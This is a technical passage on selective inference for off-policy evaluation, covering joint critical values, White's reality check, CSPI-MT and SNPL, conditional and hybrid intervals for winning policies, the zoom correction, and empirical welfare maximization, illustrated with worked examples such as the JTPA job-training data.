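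Suppose two deterministic policies in the running example choose the same action on 90% of visits. Their estimates have a correlation of about 0.9, which gives $c=1.80$ instead of Bonferroni's 1.96. Either policy passes a test against 0.10 with 118 rewarded matches, while Bonferroni requires 120 and a single test 117. The saving is much larger with many similar candidates:

| Candidates | Bonferroni | Joint, independent estimates | Joint, every correlation 0.9 |
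|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 2.37 |

When the estimates are independent, Bonferroni is only slightly more conservative than the joint method. The joint method is approximate because it assumes that the estimates are jointly normal and that their correlations can be estimated accurately from the log.

### Trading rules and the reality check

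Econometricians met the same problem when testing ways to predict financial markets, where there is only one price history and everyone searches it. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests whether the best of many forecasting models is better than a benchmark. The bootstrap version of his test works as follows:

1. Compute each model's average gain over the benchmark and note the largest.
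2. Draw a new sample of days from the data, with replacement, and use the same days for every model. (For dependent data, the method draws blocks of consecutive days.)
3. Subtract each model's original gain from its gain in the new sample, and note the largest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest difference exceeds the largest original gain.

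The subtraction treats every model as exactly as good as the benchmark, the case in which a false claim is hardest to avoid. Using the same days for every model preserves the correlations among the models.

White tried 3,654 models for predicting the daily return of the S&P 500 index, each using three of 29 technical indicators. Over 758 trading days, the best model predicted the direction of the market correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was treated as the only model tested. The reality check gave a p-value of 0.20, so the result could easily be luck. The Bonferroni correction would give a p-value of 1, because it multiplies 0.0036 by 3,654 and caps the result at 1. The gap between 0.20 and 1 shows how strongly the forecasts were correlated.

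A team can extend such a search later if it fixed the method for generating the models beforehand. It needs to store only the best result so far and the largest difference from each repetition. The candidate set should also include rules that other people tried. *Data Snooping, Technical Trading, Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* therefore expanded an earlier study's set of 26 trading rules and applied the reality check to the full set, using 100 years of daily Dow Jones data.

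White's test doesn't divide each candidate's estimated gain by its standard error, so one noisy candidate can raise the gain that all the others need to pass. With ten independent policies in the running example, the best needs an estimated gain of about 0.026. Adding an eleventh with a standard error of 0.032 raises this to about 0.05 for all of them. nm.dev's *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011) notes that poor strategies in the pool weaken the test and points to a fix by Peter Hansen, whose 2005 test standardizes the gains and reduces the influence of clearly poor candidates.

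The reality check tests whether any model is better than the benchmark, but a team with several promising candidates also wants to know which ones are. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf give a method for identifying them in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, which Donoho (2020), in *Bootstrap Reality Check & Technical Trading Rules*, lists as reading alongside White's paper. Their method passes every candidate whose test statistic exceeds the joint critical value, recomputes that value for the remaining candidates, and repeats until no more pass. It proceeds in steps like Holm's method but also accounts for the correlations between candidates, which Holm's method ignores.

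### Choosing a model's settings

Learn-then-Test uses the same corrections to choose a setting for a trained model, such as how confident an image-labelling model must be before it reports an object. The user fixes a list of settings and a limit $\alpha$ on the risk, for example the average share of false labels. For each setting, the user computes a p-value for the hypothesis that its risk exceeds $\alpha$, using calibration data held out from training. A procedure such as Bonferroni or fixed-order testing then determines which settings pass, and the user may pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data.

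*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out the algorithm with a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1 and an observed average loss $\hat R_j$ on $n$ examples,

$$p_j=\exp\!\big(-2n\,(\alpha-\hat R_j)_+^2\big).$$

With 4,000 images, 1,001 settings, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, a setting passes a Bonferroni-corrected test if its observed risk is at most 0.166. In a fixed-order test, the limit is 0.183.

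Angelopoulos and colleagues ran an experiment of this size with a sharper p-value and a looser limit of 0.5. The median number of labels per image was six with fixed-order testing and five with Bonferroni, so the choice of correction made only a modest difference.

The guarantee holds for any sample size, but importance weights widen the margin. The weighted rewards of a deterministic policy in the running example range from 0 to 10, so the Hoeffding margin for 100 candidates is 0.195, about six times the margin from the normal approximation. In this form, the method suits settings that a team can score directly on every example, without reweighting.

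### A joint test of several cutoffs

CSPI-MT, the method of Cho and colleagues, brings joint critical values to safe policy improvement. It applies to policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Moving the cutoff affects only people with scores between the old cutoff and the new one, so only they contribute to the estimated gain. Neighbouring cutoffs share most of these people, and their estimates are therefore highly correlated. The procedure has five steps:

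1. Put 20% of the records in a tuning set and 80% in a test set.
2. On the tuning set, estimate each cutoff's gain with a doubly robust estimator and predict its chance of passing a test of the planned size. Put the cutoff most likely to pass on a shortlist.
3. Consider the cutoffs with a higher estimated gain, starting with those most correlated with the first. Add one if the predicted lower bounds of all shortlisted cutoffs, using the joint critical value, stay above zero.
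4. On the test set, estimate the gains and their covariance again, simulate the joint critical value, and pass every cutoff whose lower bound is above zero.
5. Deploy the passing cutoff with the highest estimated gain in the whole log. If none passes, keep the baseline.

The last step reuses the test data, but the simultaneous bounds already cover any choice among the cutoffs that pass. (The published pseudocode subtracts a critical value that is negative, which would raise the bounds, so anyone implementing it should reverse the sign.)

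A simpler version, CSPI, tests only the cutoff with the highest product of estimated gain and chance of passing. Suppose the portal's two groups of visitors are the top two bands of a score, so that changing one group or both amounts to choosing a cutoff. If the tuning set estimates both gains correctly, the products are 0.015 × 80% = 0.012 for changing the first group alone and 0.018 × 56% = 0.010 for changing both, so CSPI would test the change for the first group. CSPI-MT would start with the same policy and consider adding the one that changes both groups. The two estimates have a correlation of 0.6, which gives a joint critical value of 1.90. The gain from changing both groups is only 1.8 standard errors, so CSPI-MT would leave that policy out and keep the smaller margin for the first.

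Cho and colleagues compared both versions with high-confidence policy improvement, which they adapted to test the difference from the baseline. In one synthetic problem, the average treatment effect rose steadily with the score. In another, only the 12.5% of people with the highest scores benefited, and the 12.5% with the lowest were harmed. The French data came from an experiment comparing publicly and privately run job counselling. In these simulations, the score was age, the outcome was re-employment within six months, and each resampled 25,000 people.

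Both versions passed candidates more often without exceeding the allowed error rate. At the strictest error levels, their average gain was also at least four times that of the older method with a t-test. This ratio overstates the improvement, because the older method rarely passed anything at those levels. CSPI reached similar multiples with a single candidate, so most of the advantage must come from something other than testing several candidates, probably the reward model, which makes the estimates less noisy. Testing several cutoffs helped most in the second synthetic problem, where many people didn't respond to treatment and the cutoff chosen on the tuning set was unstable.

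### A follow-up that uses the whole log

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, shortlists and tests policies on the same records instead of splitting the data. It adds random noise to the scores used for shortlisting. With enough noise, changing one record barely affects which policies make the shortlist, so the shortlist can't depend much on luck in the data. In the paper's experiments, lowering the allowed error rate from 10% to about 8% accounts for the remaining dependence. The joint bounds then need to cover only the shortlist of at most ten policies, not all the candidates.

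One test of SNPL used data from a company's experiment with text messages. The aim was to find, among 2,949 policies, one that increased user retention without raising message costs by more than half. With 12,000 records and finite-sample bounds, SNPL found a policy that passed in 99% of simulations, while data splitting and Bonferroni did so in at most 34%. SNPL and Bonferroni made no errors.

The size of the noise suggests a simpler explanation for this success. By the published formulas, the noise had a scale of about 15, while the policies' values differ by less than 1. If the experiment used those settings, the shortlist was nearly random. It would have worked because earlier training on other data had already made many of the 2,949 policies good, and because testing ten candidates requires a much smaller correction than testing thousands. A team could get much the same benefit by drawing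 ten candidates at random before looking at the test data.

The paper's synthetic results fit this explanation. In a problem with clearer differences between policies, Bonferroni found an improvement in 54% of simulations with 2,500 candidates, while SNPL found one in 20%. With 500 candidates, the figures were 63% and 19%. Bonferroni also achieved a larger average gain than SNPL in the text-message experiment with 4,000 records and asymptotic bounds.

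### Infinite classes and policies trained on the test data

A score has infinitely many possible cutoffs, so the union bound can't give each one a share of $\delta$. But most of them are nearly the same policy. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of representative policies such that every policy in the class agrees with one of them on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of visits. With rewards between 0 and 1, two such policies differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$. If the team applies the union bound to the representatives, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$ in the class,

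$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi')-\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi'$ is the representative closest to $\pi$. For cutoffs on one score, 100 representatives spaced one percentile apart leave no cutoff more than half a percentile away. In the running example, this costs the margin of 0.033 for 100 candidates plus 0.005. Each further parameter in the policy multiplies the number of representatives, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

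The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the size of a class of policies with two actions. It is the largest number of contexts to which the class can assign the actions in every possible combination. The dimension is 1 for a cutoff on a score, and 11 for a linear rule with ten features and a constant. A class of dimension $d$ can assign actions to $n\ge d$ contexts in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways. For the linear rule and 10,000 visits, that is about $10^{37}$. A uniform concentration bound, which holds for the whole class at once, uses the logarithm of this number where the union bound uses $\ln m$:

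$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)-C\,w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(en/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\quad\text{for all }\pi\text{ in the class.}$$

Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight and $C$ is a constant that depends on the proof.

Such bounds are usually loose. In a simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues with 5,000 examples, 1,000 settings and a risk limit of 0.2, Bonferroni and fixed-order testing each found settings that passed, while a carefully optimized uniform bound found none. They attribute this to the uniform bound solving a harder problem than the task requires. White is more hopeful about large searches, arguing informally that a truly better model can still stand out as data accumulate if the search's complexity stays under control.

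A uniform bound covers policies trained on the test data, because it holds for every policy that the training could have produced. Suppose the engineers divide visitors into ten equally common types and give each type the action with the most clicks in the log. This training produces one policy but in effect compares $10^{10}$. If every policy has a true value of 0.10, the trained policy's estimate averages about 0.15 and would easily pass an ordinary test. A union bound over all $10^{10}$ policies, with an exact tail inequality instead of the normal approximation, requires an estimate of 0.18, so the trained policy, which is no better than the others, would usually fail.

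With 1,000 types, the trained policy's estimate averages about 0.70, though its true value is still 0.10. The required estimate is above 1, higher than any possible click rate, so a log of 10,000 visits isn't enough to certify any policy trained this way on the test data.

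## Confidence intervals for the winner from the full data

Simultaneous bounds hold for every candidate at once, but the portal's engineers usually report a number only for the winning rule. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, show how to use all the data to choose from a finite list and still report a valid interval for the winner. This avoids the poorer choices that come from splitting the data. In their simulations based on a job-training experiment at 13 sites, choosing a site on half of the data lowered the chosen site's average benefit by over a quarter.

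The intervals here are two-sided. An ordinary 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so its lower limit is a 97.5% lower bound.

### The winner's estimate as a truncated normal

Suppose policies A and B have independent, normally distributed estimates with the same known standard error $s$. A wins with an estimate of $x$, and B's estimate is $b$. Given this result for B, A could only have won with an estimate above $b$. Among logs like this one, A's estimate therefore follows a normal curve centred on its true value $V$, with everything below $b$ cut off and the rest rescaled. The chance of an estimate of at least $x$ is

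$$p(V)=\frac{\Phi\big((V-x)/s\big)}{\Phi\big((V-b)/s\big)} .$$

This probability rises steadily with $V$. At the true value, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, like any correct p-value. The value $\hat V_\alpha$ at which $p$ equals $\alpha$ is therefore above the true value with probability exactly $\alpha$. The estimate $\hat V_{0.5}$ is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the interval from $\hat V_{0.025}$ to $\hat V_{0.975}$ contains the true value 95% of the time.

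The argument holds for every value of $b$, so it holds for all logs in which A wins. With more than two independent candidates, $b$ is the highest estimate among the losers.

### A clear winner and a near tie

In the running example, suppose A wins with an estimate of 0.120 and both standard errors are 0.01. The ordinary interval is 0.100 to 0.140, whatever B's estimate is. The conditional interval depends strongly on it:

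| B's estimate | Median-unbiased estimate for A | Conditional 95% interval for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.100 to 0.140 |
| 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.096 to 0.140 |
| 0.110 | 0.117 | 0.081 to 0.139 |
| 0.119 | 0.052 | −0.25 to 0.130 |

When B is four standard errors behind, A would almost certainly have won anyway, so the correction is negligible. In the near tie, the interval for the click rate runs from zero to 13%.

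The near tie is so uninformative because the method uses only how far A's estimate lies above the cutoff of 0.119. If a policy were worth 0.05, its estimate would almost never reach that cutoff, but when it did, it would typically exceed the cutoff by only about 0.001, as A's does. The data therefore can't rule out a value of 0.05 for A once the analyst conditions on A having won.

For a small gap of $g$ standard errors, $p(V)$ is roughly $e^{-gt}$ when $V$ lies $t$ standard errors below the estimate. The lower limit is then about $3.7/g$ standard errors below the estimate, so halving the gap doubles that distance. Small gaps are common enough that the interval's average length is infinite, as Kivaranovic and Leeb proved.

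### Coverage for one winner or for winners on average

The conditional interval has 95% coverage among the logs in which A wins, and separately among those in which B wins. Unconditional coverage is a weaker requirement, because the interval only has to contain the winner's true value in 95% of all logs. Its coverage may be below 95% for some winners if it is above 95% for others.

The difference matters most for surprise winners. If A's true value is four standard errors below B's, A wins in only about 0.2% of logs. In those logs its estimate is far too high. An interval of plus or minus 2.24 standard errors has 95% coverage over all logs, but in the logs where A wins it contains A's true value only about half the time.

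A team that will deploy and report whichever policy wins needs only unconditional coverage, which Andrews and colleagues recommend as the default. People who see results only when certain policies win need conditional coverage. If engineers publish a result only when a new policy beats the existing system, their readers never see the logs in which the existing system won, so good coverage in those logs doesn't help them. The same is true for a regulator who reviews only the cases in which a particular drug came out best.

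### Projection and hybrid intervals

The projection method computes simultaneous intervals for all candidates and reports the winner's. The length of this interval doesn't depend on the gap between the candidates. For the two policies above, the interval is 0.098 to 0.142 in every row of the table. This is much better than the conditional interval in a near tie, but slightly too wide when A is the clear winner.

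The hybrid method combines the two in the following way:

1. Compute a projection interval at a very high level $1-\beta$. Andrews and colleagues suggest $\beta=0.005$ for a 95% interval.
2. Repeat the conditional calculation, but also condition on the true value lying inside that projection interval. For a possible true value $V$, this restricts A's estimate to the range from $\max\{b,\,V-c_\beta s\}$ to $V+c_\beta s$, where $c_\beta$ is the critical value from step 1.
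3. Use error rates of $(\alpha-\beta)/\big(2(1-\beta)\big)$ on each side, which is 2.26% instead of 2.5%.

The projection interval from step 1 excludes the true value with probability at most $\beta$, and step 3 accounts for that error so that the hybrid interval excludes the true value with probability at most $\alpha$. The hybrid interval never extends beyond the projection interval. In the near tie, it runs from 0.090 to 0.131. With a clear winner, it extends about 2.00 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval.

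In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews and colleagues simulated 2, 10 and 50 policies with independent estimates, one of which could be better than the rest. If all policies are equally good, most of the relevant figures follow from a direct calculation. Lengths are in standard errors:

| Policies | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Ordinary length | Median conditional length | Projection length | Longest possible hybrid |
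|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 3.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 78% | 3.9 | 11 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 28% | 3.9 | 14 | 6.6 | 7.8 |

The 95% coverage for two policies is misleading because when the interval misses the true value, it is nearly always on the same side. The interval lies entirely above the true value in 4.9% of logs instead of 2.5%.

In the simulations, the conditional interval became shorter as the true gap between the best policy and the others grew. Its median length was less than the projection interval's once the gap exceeded four standard errors. With 10 or 50 policies, the hybrid interval had a smaller median length than the projection interval at every gap. However, the median-unbiased estimate had a larger typical error than the uncorrected estimate when the policies were close in value.

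### Two experiments with opposite results

In the job-training experiment, called JOBSTART, the San Jose site raised participants' earnings by more than \$6,500 over two years, while the effects at the other sites were small. When the US Department of Labor tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was −\$1,135. The winner's curse seems to explain little of this drop, since the conditional and hybrid estimates, which correct for it, differed from the original San Jose estimate by at most \$3. Andrews and colleagues also computed the range of results that a replication should produce if the program worked equally well elsewhere, and it contained only positive values. They conclude that the effect must have been different at the new sites. They had to reconstruct the standard errors from other published results, but the conclusion would hold unless the true standard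 errors were at least 1.7 times as large as the reconstructed ones.

In the other experiment, by Karlan and List, a charity sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 people, using 36 versions of a matching offer and a control letter. The best two versions nearly tied, raising \$1.52 and \$1.51 per letter. The table also shows how the methods performed when Andrews and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times and treated the original averages as the truth.

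| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Coverage in simulation | Median length in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | \$1.52 | \$0.83 to \$2.20 | 92% | \$1.88 |
| Projection | none | \$0.40 to \$2.63 | 100% | \$3.08 |
| Conditional | −\$7.49 | −\$47.66 to \$1.42 | 97% | \$5.91 |
| Hybrid | \$0.20 | \$0.19 to \$1.47 | 97% | \$2.56 |

The hybrid interval is usable, but the hybrid point estimate is too low to use. It lies almost at the lower end of the interval and far below the \$0.81 that the control letter raised. The same happens in the near tie between the two portal policies, where the hybrid estimate is 0.091. After a near tie, a team does better to report the interval without a corrected point estimate.

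### Correcting only for serious competitors

A projection interval for forty rules corrects for all forty, even if thirty-five were unlikely to win. The hybrid interval adapts to the gaps, but it needs a normal approximation and a known covariance matrix. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a "zoom correction" that adapts to the number of close competitors and works with any valid limit on the size of the errors.

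The method tests every possible list of the candidates' true values against the data. A list passes if every candidate's estimate is within a common margin $r$ of its listed value, or within half the distance between that value and the best value in the list, if that is larger. A candidate far behind the best has such a wide margin that it uses up almost none of the permitted error probability, which leaves more for the others and makes $r$ smaller. The confidence interval for the winner contains every value the winner has in at least one passing list.

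With a union bound, the winner's lower margin solves a single equation. Let $S(r)$ limit the probability that one estimate misses by more than $r$, and let $\hat\Delta_j$ be the distance between the winner's estimate and candidate $j$'s. Then

$$\alpha=\sum_{j=1}^m S\!\left(\max\Big\{r,\ \frac{\hat\Delta_j-r}{3}\Big\}\right).$$

If 35 of 40 rules are extremely far behind the winner, the zoom correction's margin for a 95% interval falls from 3.23 standard errors to about 2.58, the Bonferroni margin for the remaining five. But a rule starts to drop out of the correction only when it is more than four Bonferroni margins behind the winner, which is 12.9 standard errors for 40 rules. In the running example, the winner's estimate is about 0.12 and the standard error is 0.01, so even a rule with no clicks is only 12 standard errors behind, and the zoom correction gives the same lower limit as Bonferroni.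 With a million records instead of 10,000, the standard error would be 0.001, and rules more than 1.3 percentage points behind would start to drop out.

Zrnic and Fithian compared their zoom correction with the other methods on simulated data with 10 to 1,000 candidates. The hybrid interval was about as long as the zoom interval, but longer with many candidates, and the conditional interval was often very wide. On temperature records, the conditional method gave the shortest intervals for the warmest and coldest places on Earth but very long ones for the warmest and coldest days of the year. They also applied the zoom correction to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The models' scores there depend on each other in complicated ways, which rules out methods that need a covariance matrix. On the site's main measure of strength, the zoom correction narrowed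 the set of possible best models to one, while Bonferroni left several.

The same interval is also valid for the value of the truly best candidate, and an extension covers the top $k$ candidates together.

### Several winners

A team that deploys three rules to different parts of the portal needs all three intervals to be right. With three separate 95% intervals, the probability of this is only guaranteed to be at least 85%. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) studies this combination of selection and multiple testing, including selection rules that don't fix the number of winners in advance, such as keeping every option with a statistically significant effect.

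Reports that rank all the candidates have another problem, since low-ranked estimates tend to be too low. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to options below first place.

### Why the bootstrap fails at ties

The bootstrap correction estimates the winner's bias by resampling. It did well on mean squared error in the comparison by Berman and colleagues, but it undercorrects when candidates are tied.

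The bootstrap treats the estimated gaps between policies as the true ones. If two policies are equally good, their estimates still differ by chance, so in the resamples one policy really is better and wins more often than it should. For two policies whose values differ by $\Delta$ standard errors, the winner's bias in standard errors is

$$\sqrt2\,\varphi\big(\Delta/\sqrt2\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. At a tie, the bias is 0.56. The bootstrap uses the estimated gap in place of $\Delta$, and over repeated logs its correction averages only 0.40. It removes about 71% of the bias, and a larger log doesn't help because the random gap between the estimates shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. Andrews and colleagues note that bootstrap intervals fail near ties for the same reason.

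Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates*, offer a modified resampling method for the top few policies that draws new estimates from a joint normal distribution instead of resampling records. Its intervals reach their stated coverage as the sample grows, provided the analyst can estimate the covariance matrix consistently. To handle ties for the last of the top places, they suggest also including any policy whose estimate is within $C n^{-1/4}$ of the estimate in that place. This tolerance shrinks more slowly than the standard error, so in a large enough sample it includes all true ties and nothing else. At realistic sample sizes, however, the analyst's choice of $C$ matters a great deal. With $C=1$ and a log of 10,000 records, the tolerance is 0.1, so click rates of 2% and 12% would count as tied.

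### Applying the corrections to a shared log

In a randomized experiment, different people receive each treatment, so the estimates are independent. Estimates from a log share the same records. With importance weighting, the analyst can estimate the covariance between policies $j$ and $k$ as

$$\hat\Sigma_{jk}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(w_{ij}r_i-\hat V_j\big)\big(w_{ik}r_i-\hat V_k\big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of record $i$ under policy $j$. For sequences of decisions, $i$ runs over trajectories and $r_i$ is the return. For visitors who come back, it runs over visitors, with each visitor's weighted rewards added together. The doubly robust estimator works the same way, with each record's corrected prediction in place of $w_{ij}r_i$.

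The covariances move the point at which the winner's distribution is cut off. If policy $w$ wins with an estimate of $x$, the cutoff is

$$b=\max_{k\ne w}\left\{x-\frac{\hat\Sigma_{ww}}{\hat\Sigma_{ww}-\hat\Sigma_{wk}}\,\big(x-\hat V_k\big)\right\}.$$

This assumes that every covariance $\hat\Sigma_{wk}$ is smaller than $\hat\Sigma_{ww}$. A noisier candidate that is strongly correlated with the winner can set an upper cutoff instead. If two policies have equal standard errors and a correlation of $\rho$, the formula divides the gap between them by $1-\rho$, because the luck they share doesn't affect which one wins. Two deterministic policies that agree on 90% of visits have a correlation of about 0.9, so a gap of 0.1 standard errors counts as a full standard error. With estimates of 0.120 and 0.119, the conditional interval is then 0.081 to 0.139, instead of −0.25 to 0.130 for independent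 estimates. An analyst who ignored the correlation would report a corrected estimate of 0.052 instead of 0.117.

The conditional method needs only the winner's variance and its covariances with the other candidates, while projection with joint critical values needs the whole covariance matrix, which has about half a million distinct entries for 1,000 policies. Andrews and colleagues prove that their methods work in large samples with an estimated matrix, even when candidates are nearly tied, but only if the number of candidates stays fixed as the log grows.

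The conditional method needs a very accurate normal approximation because it relies on the exact shape of the curve near the cutoff, which is sometimes far out in the tail. In the running example, a deterministic policy's estimate can change only in steps of 0.001, the contribution of one click. The near tie between 0.120 and 0.119 is a difference of one click, and removing one more click from B would raise the lower limit from −0.25 to about −0.06. Two independent, equally good policies have the same number of clicks in about 3% of logs, and the conditional formula gives no interval for those ties.

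The fundraising simulation is some evidence that the corrected intervals work on skewed data. Each version of the letter brought in only about 20 donations, and the intervals still had at least 95% coverage, although the corrected estimates were somewhat too low. The simulation isn't evidence about policies whose estimates depend on one or two records with weights of 1,000. For those, a team can use the zoom correction with an error limit that doesn't assume normality, but the interval will be much wider.

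The truncation argument works only if the analyst knows the exact rule that selected the policy. The simplest rule is to pick the highest estimate, but the method also covers selection by another score, such as a test statistic or a weighted index of several outcomes. If the team chooses by lower bound and the estimates are independent, the cutoff for the winner's estimate is the runner-up's lower bound plus the winner's own margin. In the earlier example, where policy A (0.120) beat the noisier policy B (0.150) on its lower bound, accounting for this cutoff reduces the lower limit of A's 95% interval from 0.098 to 0.088.

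The calculation is wrong if the engineers depart from the selection rule it assumes, for example by picking the second-best candidate because it is easier to maintain, or by dropping the winner when its corrected estimate disappoints them. It is also wrong for an adaptive search, where the list of candidates itself depends on the log. Projection allows any choice from a list fixed in advance, so it is safer when nobody can say exactly how the team decided.

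### Sequential decisions with several best policies

For sequential decisions, analysts often want an interval for the value of the best possible policy rather than of one from a short list. Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, shows that standard methods can fail when policies tie for the highest value, because the maximum has a kink there. A small change in the data can raise one tied policy's value and lower the other's, and the maximum rises with whichever goes up. The estimate of the highest value then doesn't have a normal distribution, even in a large sample. The problem doesn't arise if the tied policies respond identically to every small change, as two policies that differ only in irrelevant ways would.

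Wei's method, NSAVE, updates its estimate of the best policy as it works through the episodes and evaluates that changing policy step by step. The errors then average out so that a normal approximation still holds when several policies are optimal, but the method loses some precision when only one is. It assumes many independent episodes of equal length from a system whose behaviour doesn't change over time. Policies that always take the same action in a given situation can also lack enough matching data in the log, which is a separate problem from ties for the best policy.

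Wei applied the method to a trial of Drink Less, an app for reducing alcohol consumption. Each day, the trial randomly sent users a new notification, the standard one, or none. The method gives an interval for the best achievable value, but a team about to deploy a specific learned policy needs an interval for that policy's value. Wei recommends projection as the baseline for this second interval. Projection is valid in large samples if the policies' estimates are jointly close to normal.

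## Treatment rules chosen from a large class

Most intervals for a winner assume a short list of candidates. A public agency may instead consider every rule of the form "offer training if prior income is below $a$ and schooling is below $b$ years", and use an optimizer to find the best $a$ and $b$. Economists who study such rules have mainly asked how much welfare the chosen rule loses compared with the best one, rather than how much welfare it will produce.

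### Maximizing estimated welfare

Empirical welfare maximization is a method from Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, which *Econometrica* published in 2018. Each record holds a person's characteristics $x_i$, whether the person was treated ($a_i=1$) or not ($a_i=0$), and an outcome $r_i$. The analyst fixes a class $\Pi$ of deterministic rules in advance and picks

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}\,r_i}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)} .$$

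The score is the importance-weighted estimate of a rule's value. "Welfare" means the average outcome, from which the analyst can subtract the cost of treatment. The analyst can restrict the class to meet legal or ethical limits or to keep the rules simple, and the method also allows a cap on the share of people treated.

A more familiar approach is to fit a regression and treat everyone with a positive predicted effect. If the regression has the wrong shape, the rule can be poor even with unlimited data. Maximizing welfare over linear rules leads to the best linear rule in large samples, whatever the true shape.

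Adding a constant to every outcome can change which rule the method selects, because rules that match more records by chance receive more of the constant. An analyst who tries several codings of the outcome therefore makes more comparisons than the size of the class implies. Kitagawa and Tetenov avoid this problem by subtracting the sample mean from every outcome before selecting a rule.

### Why the chosen rule is close to the best one

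Let $\pi_*$ be the best rule in the class. The regret splits into three parts:

$$V(\pi_*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi_*)-\hat V(\pi_*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi_*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. Each of the other two is at most the largest estimation error in the class, so

$$V(\pi_*)-V(\hat\pi)\le 2\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big| .$$

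It remains to limit that largest error. With VC dimension $v$ in place of the number of candidates, Kitagawa and Tetenov obtain

$$\mathbb E\big[V(\pi_*)-V(\hat\pi)\big]\le C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac vn},$$

where $M$ is the width of the range of outcomes, $\kappa$ is the smallest probability with which the log assigned either treatment, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The bound holds for every sample size. They also prove that no method can guarantee an average regret below about $0.03\,M\sqrt{v/n}$ once $n$ is at least $16v$.

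For a linear rule with ten features ($v=11$), 10,000 visits, coin-flip assignment and outcomes with a range of one, the upper limit on regret is 0.066 times $C$ and the lower limit is 0.001. These limits are too far apart to forecast the regret in a particular log. The formula is more useful for planning, since under it a team needs four times the data to halve the upper limit.

The regret can shrink faster, at a rate between $\sqrt{v/n}$ and $v/n$, if the class contains the ideal rule and few people have treatment effects close to zero. This result excludes populations in which the treatment has no effect on some people. Regret is measured against the best rule in the class, so it can be small even when every rule in the class is bad.

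### Job training in the United States

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied the method to the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study. The study randomly assigned two thirds of its applicants to be eligible for training, job-search assistance and other services over 18 months. The data cover 11,204 adults and their earnings in the 30 months after assignment.

The rules could use years of education and earnings in the previous year. Kitagawa and Tetenov left out race, gender and age, which policymakers usually can't use. One class of rules set a cutoff on each variable and treated people above or below it. Another treated people whose weighted sum of the two variables exceeded a threshold. The table gives estimated gains over treating nobody, per member of the population, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them. The gains in the last two columns are net of the average cost of \$774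 per person assigned to treatment.

| Rule | Share treated | Gain in earnings | Share treated, with cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | \$1,157 (\$513 to \$1,801) | 100% | \$385 (−\$259 to \$1,028) |
| Best pair of cutoffs | 93% | \$1,277 (\$519 to \$2,034) | 83% | \$687 (−\$71 to \$1,445) |
| Best linear score | 90% | \$1,408 (\$592 to \$2,225) | 90% | \$712 (−\$107 to \$1,532) |
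| Linear regression | 100% | \$1,157 | 96% | \$466 |
| Kernel regression | 82% | \$1,867 | 69% | \$1,257 |

The regression favoured people with higher prior earnings, while the best linear score favoured people with lower prior earnings. Kernel regression, which fits a flexible curve, produced a patchwork of treated and untreated groups that an agency would find hard to explain to applicants.

Both searched classes include treating everyone, so their best estimates couldn't have been lower than \$1,157. The additional \$120 and \$251 above that figure are therefore weak evidence that targeting helps. After subtracting costs, every interval in the table includes zero.

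### The maximized gain is too high

Kitagawa and Tetenov warn in their supplement that the maximized welfare overestimates the welfare of the chosen rule, and that the bias grows with the complexity of the class. A regret bound doesn't remove this bias. If a treatment affects nobody, every rule is equally good and regret is zero, but the chosen rule still appears to produce a gain.

That false gain is easy to calculate in two cases. The unit here is the standard error of the estimated gain from treating everyone.

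If each rule in the class treats everyone below some cutoff on a continuous variable, raising the cutoff adds people one at a time. When the program has no effect, the estimated gain follows a random walk, whose highest point averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, standard errors. In the JTPA data the standard error is about \$329, so picking the best-looking cutoff for such a program would show an average gain of about \$260.

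If the class instead divides people into $v$ equally large groups and may treat each group separately, its VC dimension is $v$. The search treats only the groups with positive estimates, and the false gain averages $0.40\sqrt v$ standard errors. For ten groups that is 1.26 standard errors, or about \$415. This bias grows with $\sqrt v$, as the regret bound does, but the regret in this example is zero.

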